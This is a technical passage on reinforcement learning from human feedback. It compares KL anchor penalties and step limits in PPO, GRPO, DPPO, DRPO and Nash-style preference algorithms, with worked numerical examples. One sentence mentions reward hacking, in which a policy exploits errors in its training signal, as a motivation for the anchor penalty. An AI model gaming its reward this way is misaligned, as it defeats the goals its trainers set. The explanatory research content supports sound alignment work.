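The step that these methods approximate has a simple form. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) describes it as maximising the expected advantage minus a KL penalty to the old policy, with clipping as a heuristic substitute. For whole responses to one prompt, the advantage is the score minus a constant, so the problem is

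maximise E_π[r] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t)

It has the same shape as the anchored objective, with π_t in place of π_ref and 1/η in place of β. The same derivation gives

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η r(y)) / Z

In the yes/no example, with a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "no" and η = 0.2, each step multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^0.2, or 1.22. The first step takes the probability from 0.5 to 0.55. Seven steps take it to 0.80, which is the anchored optimum for β = 0.72. An anchored run would settle there, but these steps keep raising the probability, which is above 0.99 after 25 steps.

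Taking k steps multiplies the starting policy by exp(kηr), so the tilt, kη, grows for as long as training continues, whereas the tilt of the anchored optimum is fixed at 1/β. A smaller η only delays the point at which the policy always answers "yes".

### How small steps add up

TRPO's quadratic approximation also gives a rough estimate of how far many limited updates can move a policy. If one update Δθ produces a divergence of κ nats, then n identical updates change the parameters by nΔθ. The approximation is quadratic in this change, so the estimated divergence from the starting policy is n²κ. A hundred updates of 0.001 nats each, all in the same direction, produce a divergence of 100² × 0.001, or about 10 nats.

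If the updates point in unrelated directions, the cross terms between them cancel on average and the divergence is only nκ, or about 0.1 nats. Both runs stay within the same step limit, but one ends with a hundred times the other's divergence from the starting policy.

In the earlier example of six rounds from 0.5 to 0.8, the rule for a single direction gives six times the sum of the rounds' divergences, or about 0.20 nats, which is close to the true value of 0.193. The approximation is much less reliable at 10 nats, because F changes as the policy moves.

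Actual training lies between the two cases. Sampling noise pushes updates in unrelated directions, but a fixed reward model keeps rewarding the same features, such as longer answers or a more cheerful tone. The run by Huang and colleagues that ended around 50 nats from the reference model had about 1,950 rounds. If its updates had gone in unrelated directions, each round would have had to move the policy by 0.026 nats, which is comparable to the 0.02 nats of a PPO update that Schulman's team plotted for a simulated hopping robot. If they had all gone in the same direction, 0.000013 nats a round would have been enough. No practical step limit is that tight, so a step limit can't replace the KL penalty in keeping the policy near its starting point.

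### The centre of the step and the source of the samples

So far, the limit has measured distance from the previous policy π_t, and the samples have also come from π_t, which makes it the denominator of the ratio. TRPO's derivation lets the samples come from any distribution q that covers the actions π_t might take. The ratio π/q then corrects for the sampling, while the constraint still measures the divergence from π_t. For Atari games, Schulman, Levine and their co-authors found that drawing actions uniformly at random could explore better than drawing them from the policy.

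In textbook PPO one policy does both jobs, but large language model systems often separate them by accident. They generate text with an inference engine, software built for speed, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. Two things then pull the sampling policy μ away from π_t:

- Stale samples. The inference engine may still be running an older copy of the parameters, and the program usually takes several optimiser steps on each batch, so the policy moves on while the samples stay the same.
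- Numerical differences. The two engines round numbers differently and implement some operations differently. Even with identical parameters, they assign somewhat different probabilities to the same token. Low-precision formats such as 8-bit numbers, which speed up generation, widen the gap.

The ratio must use the probabilities under μ to correct for how the samples arose, but the limit can be measured from either μ or π_t. Many open-source programs pass the batch through the training engine again to recompute the probabilities under π_t, and measure the limit from those. Qi's team compared the two choices by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should eventually reach 100%. Methods that measured the limit from μ stayed stable and came close to 100%. A method with a clipping limit centred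 on the recomputed π_t collapsed. When the team changed only the centre of one of its own stable methods to π_t, the gap between the engines grew and that method collapsed too.

This result makes sense because the surrogate's estimate is reliable near μ, the policy that generated the samples. A limit centred on π_t does not count any existing gap between π_t and μ, so the policy can move away from μ even if each update stays within the limit. Measuring from μ also avoids the extra pass through the training engine, which the team says cuts training costs by about 25%. The evidence comes from a single small model on a test designed to expose instability, but the two comparisons agree.

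In the same test, methods with no limit collapsed even though learning rates in this kind of training are only around one in a million. Blocking only the updates that lowered a sampled token's probability by 0.5 or more after a negative advantage kept training stable, though these were at most 0.5% of all updates. A looser threshold of 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse, and neither did a 0.5 threshold measured from π_t.

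### Better measures than the ratio

The clipping rule has another weakness when the vocabulary is large. The total variation distance between μ and π at one position equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from μ. Clipping uses |ρ − 1| for only the one token drawn, which Qi and colleagues describe as a noisy single-sample estimate of the distance.

Clipping can block a small change in the policy and allow a much larger one. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, and clipping blocks the change. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual bound of 0.8, and clipping leaves it alone. But the rare token's probability has changed by only 0.01, and the common token's by 0.19. If the rest of the vocabulary is treated as a single alternative, the KL divergences from the old policy are 0.0095 nats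 for the rare token's change and 0.18 nats for the common token's, which is 19 times as large. Low-probability tokens also come up fairly often. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that 7.8% of tokens sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, had a probability of 0.01 or less.

Several recent methods keep the surrogate and replace the clipping test. *TROLL* (2025), by Becker and colleagues, is the closest to TRPO. Whenever the network proposes a next-token distribution π̃, a projection layer finds the distribution closest to π̃ whose divergence KL(π‖π_t) is below a set bound. When the proposal breaks the bound, the solution is a weighted geometric average of the proposal and the previous policy,

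π ∝ π̃^w · π_t^(1−w)

with the weight w as large as the bound allows. The method enforces an actual KL limit at every token, at the cost of solving a small optimisation problem for each one. Per-token limits still add up along a response, so 1,000 tokens at the bound amount to 1,000 times the bound.

Divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), from Qi's team, drops some tokens' gradients as PPO does, but uses a different test. It measures how far the next-token distribution has moved from μ, and drops a token's gradient if that distance exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. Comparing full distributions over the vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO uses two approximations. The binary one divides the vocabulary into the sampled token and everything else, which reduces total variation to |π(a|s) − μ(a|s)|. The other tracks the 20 most likely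 tokens and pools the rest. With δ = 0.15, the binary test drops the gradient of the common token in the example above and keeps the rare token's.

DPPO still has no way of pulling the policy back. Divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), from Yao's team, subtracts a smooth penalty from each token's term instead:

ρ · A − (|A|/(2δ)) · μ(a|s) · (ρ − 1)²

For a token that is moving away from μ, this penalty multiplies the usual gradient by 1 − |π − μ|/δ. The gradient weakens as the shift grows, reaches zero when the shift equals δ, and reverses beyond that. For the common token above, with δ = 0.15, the multiplier is 1 − 0.19/0.15, or about −0.27, so the update pushes its probability back towards 0.99. The factor |A| scales the penalty to the size of the advantage, so the gradient reverses at the same shift, δ, for every token. Removing |A| made training less stable in two of the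 team's tests.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, noticed a mismatch within DPPO. It uses a divergence to decide whether the policy has moved too far, but still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether the next update would make matters worse. They calculated the second answer from the divergence as well. If k is the sampled token, a step that makes it more likely changes KL(μ‖π) at a rate proportional to

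(π_k − μ_k) + Σ_i π_i · (μ_i − π_i)

The first term has the same sign as ρ − 1, so PPO and DPPO use only that part. The second accounts for the rest of the vocabulary, whose probabilities must change when the sampled token's does, and including it can reverse the sign. Suppose three tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 under μ, and now have 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. If the second token has a positive advantage, the update looks harmful because it moves that token's ratio, already 1.5, further from 1. But raising that token takes probability mainly from the first one, which is far above its probability under μ. The formula gives 0.05 − 0.23 = −0.18, so the update would reduce the divergence. The predictive mask therefore keeps the update, while DPPO drops it.

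| Method | Quantity limited at each token | Distance measured from | Effect past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO clipping | ratio of the sampled token | π_t or μ, depending on the program | gradient switches off |
| TROLL | KL over the next-token distribution | π_t | projection returns the distribution to the bound |
| DPPO | probability shift, or an approximate KL | μ | gradient switches off if the ratio is moving away from 1 |
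| DRPO | probability shift of the sampled token | μ | gradient reverses |
| Predictive mask | KL over the 20 likeliest tokens and the rest | μ | gradient switches off if the step would raise the KL |

### How much the replacements gained

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics training, in which a program checks the answers. Qi's team ran DPPO in five large configurations on about 13,000 problems and tested the models on AIME, an American competition for strong school students. DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with a widened upper clip bound, and its training stayed stable, while the baselines often collapsed. Another of their experiments supports the diagnosis about rare tokens. Ordinary GRPO learned considerably faster when they removed the clip bounds only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing both bounds worked best, because with just the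 lower bound removed, the policy started quickly but then lost its variety and performance fell.

Yao and colleagues compared DRPO with GRPO, DPPO and an unlimited surrogate in six settings, and DRPO matched or exceeded the best of them in each. Some of the other results complicate the earlier finding that a limit is essential, because in some settings the unlimited surrogate already did well and clipping made things worse. But the unlimited surrogate lost accuracy in three of the six settings, and nobody could have predicted which three. In one of them, accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17 on a four-billion-parameter model.

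The DRPO result is harder to interpret because the paper gives its threshold as 12.5, although a probability can't shift by more than 1. If 12.5 is the δ of the formula, the multiplier on the gradient stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and never changes sign, so the pull back towards μ can't explain the gains. If it is instead a penalty strength equal to 1/δ, the threshold is a plausible 0.08. The second reading fits a further test, in which applying the penalty only to tokens beyond DPPO's boundary performed about as well as the full method. This suggests that the correction outside the boundary produces most of the gains.

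The predictive mask made a smaller change. In a check over 61 seeds, an average of 1,435 tokens per batch lay outside the trust region, and the ratio and predictive rules disagreed on about 82 of them. Among these disputed tokens, the divergence then grew for 36.9% of those the ratio rule kept and 34.2% of those the predictive rule kept. The predictive rule did better in 38 of the 61 seeds. If the two rules were equally good, it would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that training with the predictive mask gave higher accuracy than DPPO in all four of their settings, a better result than the token-level difference would suggest.

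These three studies share several authors, including Qi and Zhou, and use similar models, data and baselines, so they do not independently confirm one another. Only the DPPO study also includes a test with a learned reward model, the case that matters for RLHF. On two open models, DPPO's policies reached higher reward-model scores than GRPO's, and did so faster. Since a higher score on a learned reward need not mean better answers, the team also tested one of the DPPO policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its answers with a baseline's. They reported a win rate of 80.9% after a correction for length.

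## Both terms in one update, and whether the step limit changes the result

The idealised update maximises the expected score minus a penalty for leaving the previous policy π_t. Standard RLHF also subtracts the anchor penalty, so each round has three terms:

maximise E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t)

If the reward and reference model are fixed, the update steps are exact, and training runs to convergence, β alone determines the final policy and η determines only how fast training reaches it. Real runs often don't meet all of these conditions, and then η can change the final policy too.

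### Two versions of the joint update

At the best π for one round, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the objective. That requires the following quantity to be the same for every response y:

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (1/η) log(π(y)/π_t(y))

Multiplying by η and solving for π(y) gives the next policy:

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^{1/(1+ηβ)} · π_ref^{ηβ/(1+ηβ)} · exp(ηr/(1+ηβ))

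The first two exponents add up to 1, so the first two factors form a weighted geometric average of the previous policy and the reference model. The last factor tilts that average towards high scores.

This version assumes that the program recomputes the anchor penalty as the policy changes within the round. A program can instead compute the penalty once, when it scores the batch, and store it in the reward:

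R_t(y) = r(y) − β log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y))

The penalty then stays frozen at its value for π_t until the next round. The round maximises E_π[R_t] − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t), and its solution is proportional to π_t · exp(ηR_t). Writing out R_t turns this into

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^{1−ηβ} · π_ref^{ηβ} · exp(ηr)

*A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio et al., 2022) proves that a recomputed round with step size η is equivalent to a frozen round with step size η/(1+ηβ). With β = 1, a recomputed round at η = 1/2 has the same effect as a frozen round at η = 1/3. However large η is, the equivalent frozen step size stays below 1/β.

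### Why both versions stop at the anchored optimum

A run has settled when an update returns the policy it started from. In the frozen version, setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π and dividing both sides by π^{1−ηβ} leaves

π^{ηβ} ∝ π_ref^{ηβ} · exp(ηr)

Raising both sides to the power 1/(ηβ) cancels the step size η and gives the anchored optimum, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). The recomputed version leads to the same equation.

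A small example shows why the step limit has no effect there. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3, so the best response is also the rarest. At β = 1 the anchored optimum is (0.294, 0.285, 0.421), and the penalised rewards are

- 0 − ln(0.294/0.70) = 0.87 for the first response
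- 1 − ln(0.285/0.25) = 0.87 for the second
- 3 − ln(0.421/0.05) = 0.87 for the third

All three equal β log Z, the highest value that the penalised objective can reach. No response does better than the policy's average, so every advantage is zero and the gradient is zero. The policy therefore does not move at this point, and a step limit has no effect.

Changing β does move the end point. At β = 0.5 the optimum is (0.031, 0.081, 0.888).

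### The whole run as one number

If training starts at the reference model, every policy along the way has the form π_ref · exp(s·r), so the tilt s describes the whole run. At tilt s, the penalised reward of a response is

(1 − βs) · r(y) + a constant

The anchor therefore cancels a fraction βs of every difference in score. At the reference model s is 0 and the anchor cancels nothing. At s = 1/β it cancels everything, and beyond that point it reverses the ranking of the responses. Each round raises the tilt by η times the fraction that remains:

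| Update | Tilt after the next round | Gap to 1/β shrinks each round by the factor |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | s_t + η | no fixed end point |
| Frozen anchor | (1 − ηβ) s_t + η | 1 − ηβ |
| Recomputed anchor | (s_t + η)/(1 + ηβ) | 1/(1 + ηβ) |

The recomputed factor is always between 0 and 1, so that version converges for any η. The frozen version converges only when 1 − ηβ is between −1 and 1, so ηβ must be between 0 and 2. If ηβ is 1, it reaches the optimum in one round. If ηβ is between 1 and 2, it overshoots the optimum every round, but by less each time.

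The next table follows the three-response example at β = 1, where the optimal tilt is 1. The number in brackets is the probability of the best response, which is 0.42 at the optimum.

| Round | Frozen, η = 0.5 | Recomputed, η = 0.5 | No anchor, η = 0.5 | Frozen, η = 2.5 | Recomputed, η = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.05) | 0 (0.05) |
| 1 | 0.50 (0.17) | 0.33 (0.11) | 0.50 (0.17) | 2.50 (0.96) | 0.71 (0.26) |
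| 2 | 0.75 (0.28) | 0.56 (0.19) | 1.00 (0.42) | −1.25 (0.002) | 0.92 (0.37) |
| 3 | 0.88 (0.35) | 0.70 (0.26) | 1.50 (0.71) | 4.38 (0.999) | 0.98 (0.41) |
| 4 | 0.94 (0.38) | 0.80 (0.31) | 2.00 (0.89) | −4.06 (0.000) | 0.99 (0.42) |
| 5 | 0.97 (0.40) | 0.87 (0.34) | 2.50 (0.96) | 8.59 (1.000) | 1.00 (0.42) |

At η = 2.5 the frozen run diverges. The stored penalty is zero in the first round, so the policy overshoots the optimum and reaches a tilt of 2.5. The second round uses penalised rewards of −1.5r, which favour the worst response. The recomputed version avoids this because its penalty grows as the policy moves within the round.

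The first frozen round gives the same policy with or without the anchor (0.50 in both columns). For a small change to the policy, the score grows in proportion to the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. In the example, a tilt of 0.1 raises the average score by about 0.059 and the KL divergence by only 0.0030 nats. The first gradient step of any run that starts at the reference model therefore doesn't depend on β, and the anchor takes effect only once the policy has moved.

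Without the anchor, the policy passes through the anchored optimum in round 2 and continues, like the earlier yes/no policy, towards always giving the highest-scoring response. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), exact steps of this kind bring the average score to within an amount proportional to 1/(ηt) of the best possible score.

### Stopping early

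Most runs stop after a fixed budget of rounds, whether or not the policy has settled. After T frozen rounds the tilt is

s_T = (1/β) · (1 − (1 − ηβ)^T)

If ηβT is much less than 1, the tilt after T rounds is close to ηT, and β has almost no effect on it. For example, if β is 0.05 and η is 0.01, the anchored optimum has a tilt of 20, and halving the gap to it takes about 1,390 rounds. After 200 rounds the policy has a tilt of only 1.90, compared with 2.00 for a run with no anchor.

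| β | η | Tilt after 200 rounds | Tilt at convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.81 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.63 | 20 |

In a short run, doubling β barely changes the final policy, while doubling η nearly doubles its tilt. Most of the regularisation therefore comes from the step size and the number of rounds.

A run stopped early at a tilt of 1.90 has reached the anchored optimum for β = 0.53, a stronger anchor than the one in its settings. This policy has the highest average score of any policy at the same KL divergence from the reference model. With exact steps, a tighter step limit or an earlier stop therefore only moves the result along the curve of best score against KL divergence.

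### Runs that fall below the curve

On the classifier task, the PPO runs of Ziegler and colleagues scored well below this curve until longer training closed most of the gap. Stopping early can't by itself explain the shortfall, because if each step had been exact, the runs would still have been on the curve, at a smaller divergence.

The height of the gap has an exact meaning. The penalised objective J equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), so if a policy π and the anchored optimum π* are equally far from the reference model, their average scores differ by

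E_{π*}[r] − E_π[r] = β · KL(π‖π*)

In the three-response example, the optimum for β = 1 lies 0.68 nats from the reference model and has an average score of 1.55. The policy (0.157, 0.793, 0.050) is also 0.68 nats from the reference model, but its average score is only 0.94. It gives the second response more probability than the reference model does and leaves the third response's probability unchanged. The 0.61 difference in score equals this policy's KL divergence from the optimum.

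The policies in Ziegler's runs had presumably made changes of this sort, which increased the divergence but brought little reward, and further training corrected most of them. The comparison varied the divergence and the length of training but not the step limit, so it can't separate the effects of clipping, sampling noise and the network's constraints.

### Shared parameters and noise

The tilt formula assumes that each response's probability can change independently. Updating a network changes all of them together, so the final policy can depend on the sequence of updates.

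Suppose again that a model puts an apology in each of two sentences independently with probability p, and that the reference model has p = 0.2. This time a reply with two apologies scores 1, a reply with none scores 0.5, and a reply with exactly one scores 0. The average score, p² + 0.5(1 − p)², falls until p = 1/3 and then rises. With β = 0.05, the penalised objective has a peak of 0.48 near p = 0 and another of 0.84 near p = 1.

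A run that changes the policy gradually can get stuck at the lower peak, because the step limit's gradient is zero at π_t and so can't move the policy away. Which peak a run reaches depends on the step size η. If each round solved the joint problem exactly, a run with η = 1 would lower p to about 0.16 in the first round and continue towards 0, while a run with η = 10 would jump to the higher peak at once. A policy that could set the probability of each reply separately would end up giving two apologies almost every time with either step size.

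No practical algorithm makes that jump. The surrogate at p = 0.2 is a straight line that slopes down, so more apologies lower the predicted score. The example shows only that the end point can depend on η once the parameters are shared. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on the anchored objective can need exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response.

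Noise gives η a second way to affect the result. Suppose that in each round the estimated difference between two responses' scores has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Under the frozen update, the log odds between the two responses never settle. They fluctuate around their optimal value with variance

ησ² / (β(2 − ηβ))

With β = 1 and σ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.58 at η = 0.5 and 0.16 at η = 0.05. The tighter limit (η = 0.05) averages the noise over more rounds, but it takes about 14 rounds to halve the distance to the optimum, while the looser one takes one. A policy saved at the end of a noisy run therefore has a random error whose size depends on the step limit.

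### Clipping in place of a KL penalty

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a PPO round with a KL penalty of the form KL(π‖π_t) is the same as one step of mirror descent, which maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. The tilt formulas rely on that penalty, which clipping doesn't provide.

The difference doesn't matter at the anchored optimum, where every advantage is zero. A clipped update has no gradient there either, so a run with exact advantages stays where it is. Away from the optimum, more than one policy often maximises the clipped objective, and the optimiser's path determines which one the round produces. In the first round of the three-response example, the advantages are −0.4, 0.6 and 2.6. With a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, every policy that gives the first response at most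 0.56, the second at least 0.30 and the third at least 0.06 reaches the same maximum. Two such policies are (0.56, 0.38, 0.06) and (0.01, 0.30, 0.69), which have average scores of 0.56 and 2.37.

Clipped rounds also don't make smaller changes as the policy approaches the optimum. If the best response has a penalised advantage of only 0.01, a KL step with η = 0.5 multiplies its probability by about 1.005. A clipped round that runs until its gradient disappears multiplies it by at least 1.2, which overshoots, and the next round has to reverse the excess. In practice, implementations take a few small gradient steps and usually stop well before the gradient disappears. How closely the policy settles then depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over each batch and the clipping range.

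In Huang, Jiang and colleagues' analysis of PPO variants, a KL penalty keeps the optimisation problem manageable, while clipping limits how many samples large probability ratios require but does not directly improve the optimisation.

### Several equally good responses

With any KL penalty to the reference model, the objective has exactly one best policy, even when several responses share the top score. That policy multiplies the reference probabilities of equally scored responses by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change.

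Without an anchor, every mixture of the top-scoring responses is optimal, and the form of the step limit determines which one training reaches. If the second and third responses in the example both scored 3, exact KL steps would preserve their original ratio of 5 to 1 and end at probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. Plain gradient ascent on the three responses' logits (the numbers that the model turns into probabilities) would instead raise the second response's logit faster than the third's, so the ratio would keep growing and the second response's probability would approach 1. In a run with no anchor penalty, the update rule can therefore determine how much variety remains among answers that are all correct.

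### Rewards that move with the policy

The remaining conditions are a fixed reference and a fixed reward. If the program replaces π_ref with a recent copy of the policy, the target moves with each replacement, and the penalty to the reference starts to act like a step limit. If engineers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest output, the reward changes too, and it depends on the path the policy took, because that path affects which responses people judge. The reward also changes in preference games, the source of most algorithms that include both penalties explicitly.

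Reward models give each response a single score, so they can't represent preferences that run in a circle. Preference games address this limitation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three responses and three equally large groups of people. Each group firmly prefers one response to another and is otherwise indifferent. Overall, people prefer the second response to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, each time by two to one.

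The method replaces the score with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer response y to a response from the current policy. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that is its own best reply when the KL penalty to the reference model applies to both players. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probabilities, so does the equilibrium policy.

The step size still cancels out of the fixed point, but it now affects whether a run gets there. Near the equilibrium, a small deviation circles around it, because promoting one response makes another the best reply. Each recomputed round multiplies the deviation by

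√(1 + η²/108) / (1 + ηβ)

where the 108 comes from the two-to-one preferences. With β = 0.05, the factor is below 1 only if η is below about 14.8. The frozen version needs η below about 8.5, whereas with a fixed reward it would tolerate anything up to 40. With no step limit at all, the factor is 1.92 and the policy swings ever further from the equilibrium. With no anchor, the factor exceeds 1 at every step size.

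When β is above about 0.096, the deviation shrinks even without a step limit. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for preference games in general. If a norm of the preference function is below 1, its mirror descent algorithm converges without the penalty for moving away from the previous policy.

Sokota and colleagues' algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, uses the recomputed update with both penalties. They call the reference policy the magnet. For two-player zero-sum games, they prove convergence when η is at most β/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. The KL divergence from the solution then shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ each round. In the circular example, with payoffs measured from an even chance, L is 1/6 and the guarantee covers η up to 1.8. That is well below 14.8, but 14.8 applies only to small deviations. In experiments,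 the algorithm converged exponentially fast in stage games from the board game Diplomacy and in small games such as Kuhn poker.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that removing the magnet from magnetic mirror descent leaves mirror descent policy optimization, which has a step limit but no anchor. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for games with hidden information, uses magnetic mirror descent with a fixed uniform magnet, which amounts to an entropy bonus, and PPO-style clipping as the step limit. The paper notes that the algorithm then converges to an entropy-regularised equilibrium, so an ideal opponent could always exploit the policy to some degree. The magnet causes this shortfall by changing the target, and the step limit does not contribute to it.

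Two algorithms for language models use the frozen mixture of the previous policy and the reference model:

| Algorithm | Weight on π_t | Weight on π_ref | Opponent in the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | 1 − ηβ | ηβ | the mixture itself |
| Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO) | 1 − ηβ | ηβ | the previous policy |

In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the two penalties separate purposes. Their η is the inverse of the step size here. The penalty to π_t keeps the updates stable, and the penalty to π_ref helps prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in its training signal. Without the penalty to π_t, each round would find the best reply to the current policy, and they warn that this greedy method can make the next policy very different from the current one.

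The exact update has a normalising constant that sums over all possible responses. INPO avoids it by working with pairs. The policy generates two responses, a judge picks the better one, and training minimises the square of

log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − ηβ log[π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)] − (1 − ηβ) log[π_t(y⁺)/π_t(y⁻)] − η/2

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the other. *COMAL* (2024), which builds on the method, writes the loss in this form. The constant cancels in each ratio. A single comparison is a noisy measurement of the difference in win rate, and the squared loss averages over many of them.

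The guarantees for both algorithms show what a moving reward costs. For Nash-MD, each round satisfies

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) · KL(π*‖π_t) + 2η²

where π* is now the equilibrium. The first term on the right is the familiar contraction. The second doesn't shrink while η stays fixed, so the bound guarantees only that the policy comes within about 2η/β nats of the equilibrium. Reducing the step size over time, as 2/(β(t + 2)), brings the bound after T rounds down to 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.05 it would take about 3,200 rounds to guarantee a divergence of 1 nat, though an upper bound of this kind may be far from what happens in practice. INPO has a bound of the same shape with a larger constant.

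Both bounds apply to the last policy, the one an engineer would deploy. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose the preferences too, within a set distance of the estimated ones. Its convergence proof for mirror descent covers only the average policy over all rounds, and deploying that average for a language model would mean storing or combining many policies.

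Starting from a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned with supervised learning, INPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over the online RLHF algorithms they compared it with. The algorithms differ in more than their penalties, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either penalty.

INPO's analysis of exact steps also assumes that the win rate of every response is known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem in which the policy almost never generates the informative responses, so the algorithm never learns their value from comparisons. There, with probability at least 1 − δ, INPO stays a constant distance from the equilibrium unless the total number of samples exceeds roughly δ · exp(1/(4β))/4. At δ = 0.1, that is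 only about 4 samples for β = 0.05, but about 1.8 billion for β = 0.01. When β is small, the anchor is weak and the target gives much more weight to rare responses, but INPO can't move towards that target until it has sampled some of them. The paper's remedy adds a separate policy that seeks out poorly covered responses and a loss term that stabilises the updates.

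## Where the two terms sit in PPO and GRPO training code

In theory, the anchor penalty and the step limit are two KL terms in one objective, but training code can apply them in different places. PPO subtracts the anchor penalty from the reward before it trains on a batch, and applies the step limit in the loss, which the optimiser minimises. GRPO usually puts both in the loss. Where the code applies the anchor penalty determines whether the penalty responds to changes in the policy during training on a batch, and sometimes also which policy training aims for.

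### One batch through PPO

A reward model gives a whole response one score, but the anchor penalty is a sum over tokens. The reward that PPO trains on is therefore a list with one number per token, as *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) points out. For token i of a response,

R_i = −β · [log π_t(y_i) − log π_ref(y_i)]

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The program records log π_t when it collects the batch, then runs the reference model over the same text to get log π_ref.

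Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute PPO's advantages, combines these rewards with the value function's predictions:

d_i = R_i + V_{i+1} − V_i

A_i = d_i + λ · A_{i+1}

Here V_i is the prediction just before token i, and the prediction after the last token is zero. With λ = 0, a token's advantage depends only on its own reward and the change in the prediction. With λ = 1, the advantage is the sum of all rewards from that token onwards, minus V_i.

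The optimiser then makes its passes, or epochs, over the batch, during which the clipping rule acts on each token's step ratio, π/π_t. The advantages already include the anchor penalty and don't change during the epochs.

### A three-token response

Suppose a response has three tokens, β is 0.1 and the reward model's score is 1. The value function's predictions are invented for the example.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
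|---|---|---|---|
| log π_t | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| log π_ref | −1.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Anchor penalty | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Reward R_i | −0.02 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Prediction V_i | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Advantage (λ = 1) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The policy makes the second token 2.7 times as likely as the reference model does, so that token accounts for most of the penalty. Without the KL penalty, and with the same value predictions, the three advantages would be 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The penalty lowers the first token's advantage by 0.12, of which 0.02 comes from its own penalty and 0.10 from the second token's. This happens because with λ = 1 each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens. The value function also trains on the penalised rewards, so its predictions come to include the average penalty. The penalty then affects the advantages mainly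 through how much a response's penalty differs from that average.

After one epoch, the log-probabilities of the three tokens are −0.9, −0.2 and −2.1. The step ratios are

e^0.1 = 1.105, e^0.3 = 1.350, e^−0.1 = 0.905

With a clip of 0.2, the second token's ratio is above the upper limit of 1.2, so its surrogate term stays at 1.2 × 0.30 = 0.36 instead of rising to 0.405, and the term's gradient is zero.

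The policy has also moved away from the reference model. At the new probabilities, the anchor penalties would be 0.03, 0.13 and −0.01, which add up to 0.15 instead of 0.12. PPO doesn't recompute them until it collects the next batch, so the stored penalties lower the advantages by the same amounts in later epochs, however far the policy moves. Only the step ratio changes. This is the frozen update from the previous section, which can overshoot when ηβ is too large.

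### Three ways to estimate a divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence at one position requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary under both models. For 1,024 responses of 512 tokens each and the GPT-2 vocabulary, that is 26 billion probabilities per model, or about 105 gigabytes at four bytes each. Most programs instead estimate the divergence using only the token that the policy sampled. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described three such estimators in a blog post, now called k1, k2 and k3.

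To estimate KL(p‖q), draw a token from p and let u be its probability under q divided by its probability under p. Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The average of k1 under p is the KL divergence by definition. The average of u under p is the sum of the probabilities under q, which is 1, so the extra u − 1 in k3 leaves the average unchanged. This term also makes every sample of k3 zero or positive, since log u is never larger than u − 1. The average of k2 is close to the KL divergence only when p and q are close.

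In the yes/no example, the policy answers "yes" with probability 0.8 and the reference model is evenly split.

| Answer | Probability under the policy | u | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| No | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average | | | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Standard deviation | | | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

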